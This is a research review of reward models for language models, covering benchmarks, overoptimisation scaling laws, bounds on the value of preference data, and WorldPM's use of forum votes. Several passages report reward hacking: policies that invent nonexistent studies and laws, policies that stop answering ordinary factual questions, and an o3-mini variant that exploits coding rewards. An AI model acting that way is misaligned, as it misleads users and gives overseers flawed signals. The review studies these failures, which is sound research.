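# Scalability, self-supervision and generalisability in reward models

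## Reward models and the three properties wanted of them

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of an AI system so that developers can train the system on the scores or use them to filter its outputs. For large language models, the score replaces a person's judgement of how helpful, correct or safe a response to a prompt is. Researchers want reward models to improve predictably as data and computation grow (scalability), learn without people labelling quality (self-supervision), and judge well on material unlike their training data (generalisability). Several recent methods gain one or two of these properties, but it is harder to establish whether they keep the others, partly because each term covers several different things.

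### Training and selecting by score

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which does not by itself make its answers useful or safe. Developers commonly address this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, developers train a reward model to predict those comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. The reward model is usually a copy of the original language model fitted with a final layer that outputs one number, as *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes.

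Before today's chatbots existed, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), a team centred on DeepMind, argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* for putting a separate network between people and the policy. Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than people can grade, so a model trained on a limited number of human judgements has to grade the rest. Their proposal assumes that a model can learn what users intend accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it.

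During training, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises

average score − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting policy. It is the average, over the trained policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The constant β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. The penalty is meant to limit overoptimisation, which means training so hard against a reward model that its scores stop tracking real quality.

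Best-of-N selection uses the same scores without training the policy. For every prompt, the developer samples N responses, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score, so the compute needed grows with N. Reward models can also select training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that keep only high-scoring responses and fine-tune a language model on them.

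### From comparisons to numbers

All these uses need scores, while people mostly supply comparisons. The usual unit of data is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. To turn such pairs into scores, researchers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

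If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the formula gives a probability of 0.82 that a person prefers A. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change this probability, because the difference is still 1.5. Only differences between scores for responses to the same prompt are meaningful, so a score of 3 on its own is neither good nor bad.

Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's label. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model gave to the opposite verdict, which is 0.18 if the annotator chose A and 0.82 if the annotator chose B. A wrong label therefore has the largest effect on the scores when the model was confident and right, which is one reason noisy labels do more damage than their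 number suggests.

Reward models come in two main kinds. A discriminative reward model outputs a number directly and can score a response without comparing it to another. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry loss. A generative reward model writes its verdict as text, sometimes after written reasoning. In the simplest design, the verdict is a single letter naming the better of two responses. Developers train a generative reward model as they would any language model, and can derive a score from the probability it gives to each letter, as Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) do in *GRAM*. Either kind may also take a reference response, which is a known good response to compare with the candidate.

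### Scalability

A reward model is scalable if it improves predictably as data, model size or computation grows, at an affordable cost. To measure this, researchers train a series of models that differ in one of these quantities and plot loss or accuracy against it. They hope to find a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the quantity cuts the loss by the same fraction. Fitting a power law to small models lets them forecast how well a larger one will perform before they train it.

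The three quantities require resources at different times. Developers collect preference data once, and this takes mostly annotators' time. A larger model needs more computation both in training and each time it scores a response. Increasing computation per judgement, such as by letting a generative model reason for longer or combining several of its verdicts, adds nothing to training but adds to every call, and a reinforcement learning run calls the reward model for every response it samples. A method can scale well with one of these quantities and badly with another, so the claim that a reward model "scales" is unclear unless it specifies which.

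In 2018, Leike and colleagues called an alignment technique "scalable" if it would keep working for agents with superhuman performance, and "economical" if it cost no more than other ways of training. Recent work tends to use "scalable" in a less ambitious sense, closer to "economical". In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that high-quality labelled pairs are too expensive and slow to collect in large volumes, and that the labels are inconsistent because annotators' standards differ. This inconsistency also makes reward models harder to evaluate. Lambert and colleagues note that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to 60 to 70% on several older test sets, so a reward model that improved past that point would show no gain on them.

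### Self-supervision

Self-supervision means training on a signal built from the data or from models' own outputs, with no person labelling quality. In practice it is a matter of degree, and sources of supervision can be roughly ordered by how directly they rely on human judgement.

Expert labels come from paid annotators or specialists, who compare responses under written instructions and sometimes mark each step of a solution. Other labels come from votes that users leave while doing something else. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses 16,038 preference pairs from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. A person still judged every pair, but without instructions or training, and nobody recorded the reasons for their choices.

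When a model provides the labels, people don't have to judge each response. For the *RMB* benchmark, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 list five features that a good answer to each query should have, then grade the responses against them. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 75.4% of sampled pairs for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness, where random guessing would give 50%. Human standards still influence the labels through the grading model's training and the criteria in its instructions.

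Pseudo-labels, which a model predicts and then treats as true, are further along. In one well-known scheme, the same model writes several responses, grades them, and trains on the best and worst as a preference pair. The structure of raw text is at the far end. Nobody has judged anything, and the text itself supplies the target, as when a model learns to predict the next word. Leike and colleagues already saw the appeal of existing films and prose, which hold a great deal of information about human intentions but very few labels. They estimated that annotating about 500,000 hours of film by hand would cost some $50 million. But Wang and colleagues observe that although raw text supplies a next word to predict, it has no ready-made signal about which of two responses is better.

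Most methods called "self-supervised" use self-supervision in one stage and human preferences in another. It is therefore useful to measure how many quality labels the whole pipeline still needs, and how the result compares with a reward model trained on the same labels without the label-free stage. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey that orders methods by decreasing human involvement. They classify each method by which part of training has come to depend less on people, and record the human input that remains. They consider scoring against a stored answer to be close to human supervision if someone had to write an answer for every task.

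One motive for moving down this order is cost. The other is that people cannot easily grade some outputs. Leike and colleagues gave machine code, folded proteins and changes with delayed effects as examples, and Zhong and colleagues add the behaviour of systems that outperform people. A label-free signal removes the need for human grading, but if nobody can tell whether an answer is good, there is no assurance that the signal is right. Leike and colleagues instead wanted to keep the human judge and train other models to assist, for instance by summarising the plot of a novel that the judge has to assess.

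### Generalisability

A reward model generalises if it is accurate on prompts, responses and preferences unlike those in its training data. Researchers test this by comparing its accuracy on in-distribution data, which come from the same source as the training data, with its accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source. The result depends a good deal on how the sources differ.

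New prompts are the mildest change. They cover other topics, tasks or languages, but the responses are judged by much the same standard. Even with this change, Zhou and colleagues found that reward models that did well in some everyday scenarios did poorly in others.

Generalising to new preferences is harder because the right verdict changes. Readers want brevity in a summary but may not want it in a story. A request for help with a violent crime calls for flat refusal, while a message about self-harm calls for some care as well. Dou and colleagues add that a criterion for ranking a set of responses often has an opposite that reverses the ranking. No fixed score can satisfy both. When annotators split evenly over the same pair, the Bradley–Terry loss drives the difference in scores towards zero, so their disagreement looks like a tie. Generalising to new preferences must therefore mean either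 that a reward model adapts after a few labelled examples or that it takes the standard as an input, for instance as a reference response. Measuring this ability includes counting the examples the model needs.

The third change comes from the policy, whose responses drift during training towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Leike and colleagues reproduced an example from Atari games, in which an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher predicted reward while its true game score collapsed. To test for this properly, researchers must train a policy and evaluate it, which Frick and colleagues regard as the ultimate test of a reward model but too expensive for routine use. One substitute is to raise N in best-of-N selection and check whether the chosen answers keep improving. Another is to use a gold reward model, a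 larger fixed model that stands in for human judgement, so that researchers can track "true" quality without collecting human ratings.

### How researchers test reward models

Most published results report static accuracy, meaning how often a reward model picks the right response on a fixed test set. Five benchmarks recur: RewardBench, its harder successor *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), RMB, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE, by Frick and colleagues), and *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which was designed to separate substance from style.

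| Benchmark | What the reward model has to do | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues) | Give the better of two responses the higher score, in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | Find the one good response among four, mostly on previously unreleased prompts from real users | 25%, apart from one subset on ties |
| RM-Bench (Liu and colleagues) | Detect subtle errors when the two responses may differ in length and formatting | 50% |
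| RMB (Zhou and colleagues) | Judge pairs, and lists where one winner must beat every loser, across 49 real-world scenarios | 50% on pairs, a third or less on lists |
| PPE (Frick and colleagues) | Agree with users' votes, and prefer correct answers to incorrect ones | 50% on pairs |

Raw scores are misleading because chance levels differ between benchmarks. An accuracy of 60% is weak on RewardBench but fairly strong on a four-way choice. Leading models on the original RewardBench scored 20 points or more lower on its successor, partly because the successor has more wrong answers per question. The ties subset is scored differently. Its questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the right answers.

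RM-Bench shows that a reward model can score a false answer above a true one when the false answer has a more elaborate style. Liu and colleagues gave one model a correct sentence stating that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. The benchmark includes each right and each wrong answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6% on these, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

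These benchmarks are still in use. *AdaJudge (2026)* lists RM-Bench among its test sets, and *Beyond Rubrics (2026)* uses both versions of RewardBench, with changes that affect comparison. It leaves out the ties subset and sets aside another 500 cases for developing its method, so its RewardBench 2 scores cover 1,263 of the original 1,865 cases. A larger limitation of all five benchmarks is that a reward model with high static accuracy can still be a poor one to train against.

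### When a rule can do the checking

Some tasks do not need a learned reward model. A program can extract the final answer to a mathematics problem and compare it with the known answer, or compile code and run it against tests. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 largely on rewards of this kind, and Yang and colleagues credit the approach with substantial progress in mathematics and programming. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes methods without a separate reward model as simpler and usually more stable, while learned reward models need costly preference data and are prone to exploitation by the policy.

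The main limit of rules is that they are hard to apply to many tasks. Dou and colleagues say that rules for writing or translation would be complicated and hard to set down in advance. Even in mathematics, a proof in ordinary language has no final answer to match, and a matching rule may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Every new task also needs its own answer or tests, which are expensive to write in expert fields. Rules can also be gamed, since a policy can learn to pass an incomplete set of tests without solving the problem.

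Where a reliable check exists, then, using a learned reward model needs justification. The case for one is strongest in open-ended work and on problems whose answers nobody has yet written down. The value of a benchmark gain therefore depends on the domain. Mathematics and code make up 757 of the 1,327 prompts in RM-Bench because checkable answers yield trustworthy labels, but in these domains a rule could often have supplied the reward. Developers would learn more about the tasks for which they have no alternative from improvement on the chat portion, which has only 129 prompts.

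### Where the properties may conflict

The three properties may conflict. One reason is that the sources with millions of preference pairs are also the ones where nobody checked the labels, and the Bradley–Terry loss gives a pair more weight when the model confidently disagrees with its label, even if the label is wrong. Does a large set of unchecked labels train a better reward model than a smaller, cleaner set, despite the errors?

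A second suspicion concerns objectives that need no labels. Because such an objective includes no judgement of quality, it doesn't define what counts as good. A model trained on it might learn what is typical of a text, or of a particular language model, and reward that instead of quality. How much human preference data would the model then need to learn what people want, and does the label-free stage reduce that amount?

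A reward model that fits its training source closely may transfer less well to other data. Wang and colleagues trained discriminative and generative reward models on the same preference data. The discriminative model was more accurate on 1,000 held-out pairs from that source, but the generative model was more accurate on RewardBench. They call the result preliminary, but a developer who had looked only at in-distribution accuracy would have picked the model that transferred less well.

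## How much more preference data buys

The most direct way to scale a reward model is to collect more preference pairs. How much the extra pairs help depends on how hard developers then optimise against the model. Researchers measured overoptimisation in detail before anyone had a formula for the value of preference data.

### Overoptimisation

Most later work builds on the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. When they optimised a policy against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising.

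Two formulas fit the results. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

best-of-N: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. With best-of-N, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is lost. The divergence for best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so 1,000 samples per prompt give a divergence of about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when logarithms are natural) and 60,000 give about 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions at 60,000.

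They suggest two causes. The first is that every proxy has some random error, so picking the highest-scoring response partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. This slows the gain but, under ordinary assumptions about the error, cannot reverse it. The second cause, to which they mainly attribute the reversal, is responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy that has learned that longer answers are better will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

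The same pattern appears when known answers replace the gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as N grows. The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning formula fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward.

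Gao and colleagues found that β shrinks smoothly as the proxy gets larger. They found no comparably clean rule for the quantity of data, though more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance.

### A model of what comparisons can reveal

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose the missing rule in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They derive it from the problem of choosing a good item from a large collection after seeing some comparisons, which is much simpler than training a neural network.

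Suppose there are n possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or the future prompt. The base policy chooses among the relevant responses independently of their rewards, so its average reward is μ. An informed policy can also use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the base policy may not exceed a budget K. Its gain, Δ, is its average reward minus μ.

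Aouad and colleagues prove that no informed policy can do better than

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling, so more comparisons cannot raise it when K is smaller, and more optimisation cannot raise it when the data term is smaller. The bound holds for error-free labels and for noisy ones that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It also applies to any method of using the comparisons, with or without a reward model.

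### Why the bound holds

The proof treats the two resources separately. Take the divergence budget first. Under the base policy, the choice of a response is unrelated to its reward R, so for any positive number t the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), the value for a normal distribution. A standard inequality then limits what the informed policy can add. If two distributions differ by a KL divergence of K, the average of any function f under the first is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the second. Setting f = t(R − μ) and dividing by t gives

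Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues had observed.

For the data, the argument starts by counting. M pairs contain at most 2M different responses, and the comparisons carry no information about any others, whose expected reward remains μ. The policy therefore cannot beat someone who knows the true rewards of all the compared responses and picks the best relevant one, or settles for μ if none is above average. On average at most 2pM of the compared responses are relevant. Let Z be the amount by which the best of them exceeds μ, or zero if none does. Since exp(tZ) is no larger than 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over these responses, its average is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

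Δ ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the smallest value is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The growth is slow because very high values are rare in a normal distribution, so enlarging an already large sample improves its best value only a little.

### What ten times the data is worth

Suppose one response in a hundred is relevant to a given prompt (p = 0.01) and K is large enough not to matter. With 300,000 comparisons, 2pM is 6,000 and the gain can be at most about 4.17σ. With ten times as many comparisons, the ceiling is about 4.69σ, which is 12% higher. Doubling the original ceiling would take around 6.5 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

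A ceiling doesn't tell a developer what is achievable, so Aouad and colleagues also construct a case with a guaranteed gain. They take √(2M) responses, rounded down, and compare every pair among them once, which uses no more than M comparisons. With error-free labels this gives a complete ranking, from which a policy can pick the best relevant response, or the best of a random subset if K is small. As long as p√(2M) is at least 4, the gain satisfies

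Δ ≥ cσ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))})

where c is a positive constant. (With noisy labels, the constant also depends on the amount of noise.) In the example, 300,000 comparisons rank 774 responses, of which about eight are relevant. The best of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.4σ above the mean. With 3,000,000 comparisons, about 24 relevant responses have a rank, and the gain is about 1.9σ.

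The factor of √2 that Aouad and colleagues give for the gap between their bounds is the limit as M grows with p fixed. The gap is wider at realistic sizes. In the example, the guaranteed gain is about a third of the ceiling.

### Data that carries across prompts

The share p stands in for generalisability. If the same responses are relevant to many prompts, a comparison made for one prompt helps with others. Aouad and colleagues call p a stylised measure that isn't central to their analysis, but its place in the formulas matters in practice.

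The upper bound depends on p only through the product pM, so raising p from 0.01 to 0.1 at 300,000 comparisons lifts the bound to 4.69σ, exactly as collecting ten times the data would. The lower bound contains p√(2M), so a tenfold increase in p has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in M. With p still at 0.01, getting the same guarantee would take 30 million comparisons.

The difference comes from how the comparisons are arranged. The upper bound allows each comparison to bring in two new responses. In the construction behind the lower bound, each new response must be compared with every earlier one, so the number of ranked responses grows only with the square root of M. The theory doesn't establish which bound better describes the trade-off between p and M in practice. Under either bound, improving transfer by a given proportion helps at least as much as collecting proportionally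 more data, although p cannot exceed 1, while M has no such limit. A developer has no obvious way to measure p, and the experiment did not vary it.

### The experiment

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M in a larger version of Gao and colleagues' set-up. Their gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, had 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 opening prompts from conversations on Chatbot Arena, had the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 600 responses to each, and split each prompt's responses into 300 pairs. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences over these 300,000 pairs.

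The researchers varied M by increasing the number of prompts from two (600 comparisons) to all 1,000. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-N selection at many values of N, and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. They also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled responses in proportion to the exponential of their proxy score. This approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally produce.

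For each candidate formula f, a straight line, a + b·f(M), was fitted to ten values of M. Four of the ten settings show the pattern. The entries are R², the share of the variation in peak gold reward that the line accounts for.

| Proxy | Labels | Optimisation | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Error-free | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
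| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Error-free | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but the choice between √(log M) and log M is much less certain. The two fit about equally well for the smallest proxy, and log M fit slightly better with noisy labels, where 33.6% of the verdicts differed from the error-free ones. √(log M) fit better by a statistically significant margin only for the two larger proxies with error-free labels. The two curves are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is nearly a linear function of log M over this range, and the fit leaves the intercept and slope free. Because these are free, the experiment tests the shape of the law but not the level of gain it predicts.

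The choice between √(log M) and log M matters little for planning, because returns diminish steeply under both. Extrapolated to 3,000,000 comparisons, √(log M) implies a further gain about 30% as large as the gain between 600 and 300,000, and log M implies about 37%. The power law that Dou and colleagues report for a label-free objective is a different kind of result, because it describes a model's loss rather than the quality of the responses it selects.

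### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption of independent rewards conflicts with the experiment. Under this assumption, a response that nobody compared has an expected reward of μ, whatever the comparisons showed. The test prompts and their responses were all new, so the theory, taken literally, predicts no gain. Independence is also a problem when no response appears in more than one pair, because a policy can then learn only which response won each pair. Choosing the winners would give a gain of 0.56σ however many pairs there were.

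The measured gains must therefore come from features that responses share, which let a network apply what it learned from one response to another. Reading the theory's "responses" as recurring kinds of response is more natural, and also makes sense of p as a measure of overlap. On that reading, the formula may describe real reward models well, but its proof doesn't explain why, and the ceiling doesn't strictly apply to them. If a few features determined quality, a modest number of comparisons might reveal nearly everything about it, leaving K as the only limit.

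The assumption of a normal distribution is a smaller concern. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold scores for four test prompts and found that all four distributions were skewed towards low scores, most strongly for a creative writing prompt, but the law still fitted.

A second assumption is that a model can take the place of people. Reward models of this size have biases of their own. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained several on human preferences, starting from Llama-3.3-70B. One, trained on English and code data, scored a concise correct answer higher than a concise incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. If a gold model has such a bias, a proxy that learns the same bias will appear to improve. The noisy labels don't address this, because they add random errors, not systematic ones. Gao and colleagues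 raised the same objection to their own work, noting that a gold model leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want.

The number of prompts is also small. Every added prompt brought 300 comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show the value of adding comparisons on the same prompts, or of spreading 300,000 comparisons over many more prompts. HelpSteer3-Preference, by contrast, has only two responses per prompt. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found that adding prompts improved a reward model's best-of-N selections more than adding responses to existing prompts did. If that holds here, a more varied dataset could do better than the curve suggests at the same M. The earlier *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) found that, for the same amount of annotation, longer rankings of responses to each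 prompt helped more than additional prompts. But that experiment fine-tuned policies directly on the rankings, so Hou and colleagues' result is more relevant to reward models.

The number of training updates also rose with M. The proxies made one pass over the data in batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement might have come from the extra updates. Gao and colleagues tested this in their own set-up and found that four passes over the same data left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass over four times as much data raised it substantially. This makes it likelier that the extra data mattered, though they used different models and larger starting datasets.

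Finally, M counts all comparisons alike. The law has no term for careful curation, such as the human-checked labels behind the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models.

### Choosing the divergence budget

Aouad and colleagues derive a rule that the optimisation budget K should grow in step with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. With p = 0.01, the rule suggests about 8 nats for 300,000 comparisons and 10.3 for 3,000,000. In best-of-N terms, ten times the preference data justifies about ten times as many samples per prompt. Since p is unknown, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting one from scratch.

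The theory supports only half of this advice. Its proxy is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, so optimising it harder never lowers expected gold reward. Performance levels off once K passes the data term. The fall Gao and colleagues observed requires a proxy with errors that optimisation can exploit, and the model has no such proxy. The experiment doesn't test the budget rule either, because the researchers found the best N for each proxy using gold reward, which a developer wouldn't have. The equation for the best N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) has the same drawback because it contains the true reward.

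Another approach starts from the reward model's error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

C/N + ε√N

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses, and C measures how rarely the base policy produces the responses that the better policy would give. As N grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good response, while the second grows because they also include more responses that the reward model overrates. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the error justifies about 1.6 times as many samples. If the squared error fell in proportion to 1/M, ten times the data would justify only about 2.2 times as many samples, compared with ten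 times as many under Aouad and colleagues' rule.

Huang and colleagues also show that a single number N cannot control both compute and caution well. They replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared change in each response's relative probability. This penalty grows quickly for responses that were rare under the base policy, where a reward model's errors can do most harm. With it, taking more samples cannot push performance below a guaranteed level. Gao and colleagues found no such protection from the KL penalty. In their experiments, gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

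Collecting data in rounds may help more. If developers gather fresh labels and retrain the reward model k times during policy training, Gao and colleagues' formula implies an extra gold reward of β·d·log k. This assumes α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test. Aouad and colleagues assume all the pairs are chosen in advance, so their model cannot show the benefit of labelling the policy's new outputs.

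The same trade-off has higher stakes for much more capable systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related model in which an agent pursues a fixed, imperfect measure of outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives good outcomes.

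### When a policy trains against the scores

Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy. Both of their methods choose among responses the original model had already written, whereas reinforcement learning can move a policy towards responses the original model would almost never write. Hou and colleagues found that gains from best-of-N are considerably larger than those from training with the same reward model.

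More data makes a proxy harder to exploit, at least in best-of-N selection. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the rise in a proxy's score had no matching rise in gold reward. At N = 64, this share fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Here too, the second fourfold increase in data reduced it less than the first.

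Under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, 41% to 66% of the final rise in proxy score was not matched by a rise in gold reward, which levelled off and fell very little. Average scores did not reveal some striking changes in behaviour. Policies trained against one proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. Those trained against another did not answer 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions, depending on the policy model. The proxies had matched accuracy, so these runs don't show whether more preference data would have prevented either behaviour.

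Exploiting a flawed reward in this way is also called reward hacking, and AI companies have looked for its wider effects in their own models. OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model o3-mini that exploited flaws in the reward for coding tasks. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this model showed some misaligned behaviour beyond the hacking, although it scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that reward hacking in reinforcement learning is becoming harder to reduce.

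## WorldPM and forum votes as ready-made labels

Each further improvement in a reward model takes several times as many preference labels as the last. Few developers can pay annotators for tens of millions of comparisons, but visitors to public forums have already made them by voting on one another's answers. For *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team turned such votes into about 15 million preference pairs and trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters on them.

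### From votes to preference pairs

The approach began at Anthropic with *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which added a stage called preference model pre-training between a language model's ordinary training and its training on human preferences. This stage used 5.8 million pairs of answers from StackExchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads, and 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism. When the final stage used only 500 pairs, the added stage helped models above about 1 billion parameters but not smaller ones. The benefit shrank with 5,000 pairs.

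In these experiments, training on the preference loss alone transferred badly and often did worse than skipping the stage. The stage worked once Askell and colleagues added a second loss for predicting the text of the better answer. They suspected that a model trained only to compare answers picks up trivial cues, such as length.

Wang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of replies to the same post. The post is the prompt, and the preferred response is the reply with more upvotes after subtracting downvotes. On StackExchange, the asker's acceptance of an answer counts as one more upvote. Most posts have a single reply and many replies have no votes, so a large part of the forum yields no pairs.

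Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs of replies with narrow and wide vote margins, and concluded that a narrow win is as good a training example as a wide one. Their figures are mixed. Training on pairs separated by one or two votes gave 79.9% on RewardBench, against 84.2% to 85.5% for wider margins. On RM-Bench, the narrowest margins gave the best result, 75.2%, and the widest gave the worst, 71.1%.

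### Why StackExchange

To choose a source, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They also tried StackExchange's mathematics board alone. They used ArmoRM, a reward model trained on conventional preference data, as a reference.

| Accuracy (%) on | StackExchange | StackExchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
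| PPE, users' votes | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |

Training on StackExchange votes gave the best results on every benchmark. Training on the mathematics board alone worked about as well as training on the whole network, even for predicting which chatbot answers ordinary users prefer, so what the model learned cannot have been mainly about subject matter. Wang and colleagues infer that people in one forum community apply much the same standard whatever the topic.

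Much of StackExchange's lead seems to come from cleaner votes. When the team used an existing reward model to remove pairs where the model's scores contradicted the votes, Quora's score on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, while StackExchange's rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%. The team attributes the difference to StackExchange's stricter moderation.

The WorldPM team nevertheless decided against filtering. A model trained only on the discarded pairs got 16% to 20% right on RewardBench, far below chance, and the team took this as a sign that those votes express real but opposite preferences. The inference doesn't follow. The discarded pairs are the ones whose votes contradict the filter, so even if the votes were random, their labels would be the reverse of the filter's, and a model trained on them would learn that reversal. Both noise and genuine disagreement would therefore produce this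 result.

### Three patterns as the data grow

The main experiment trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. The team tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on test sets from other sources, and the results fell into three groups.

Some tests pair a sound response with one that contains a deliberate factual error, digression or omission. On these tests, the loss fell as a power law at every model size. Wang and colleagues suggest the weaknesses that policies exploit in reward models may partly come from too little training data.

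On tests with right answers, the benefit depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none of the six sets, which cover code, mathematics, knowledge and instruction following. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on others, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The team calls this emergence, but three sizes are too few to show where between 7 and 72 billion parameters the change occurs, or how abrupt it is.

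More training data did not improve results on subjective tests. These tests used three sets of labels: votes from Chatbot Arena, trained annotators' ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, and GPT-4's judgements from RMB. Loss on these soon levelled off or began to rise, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

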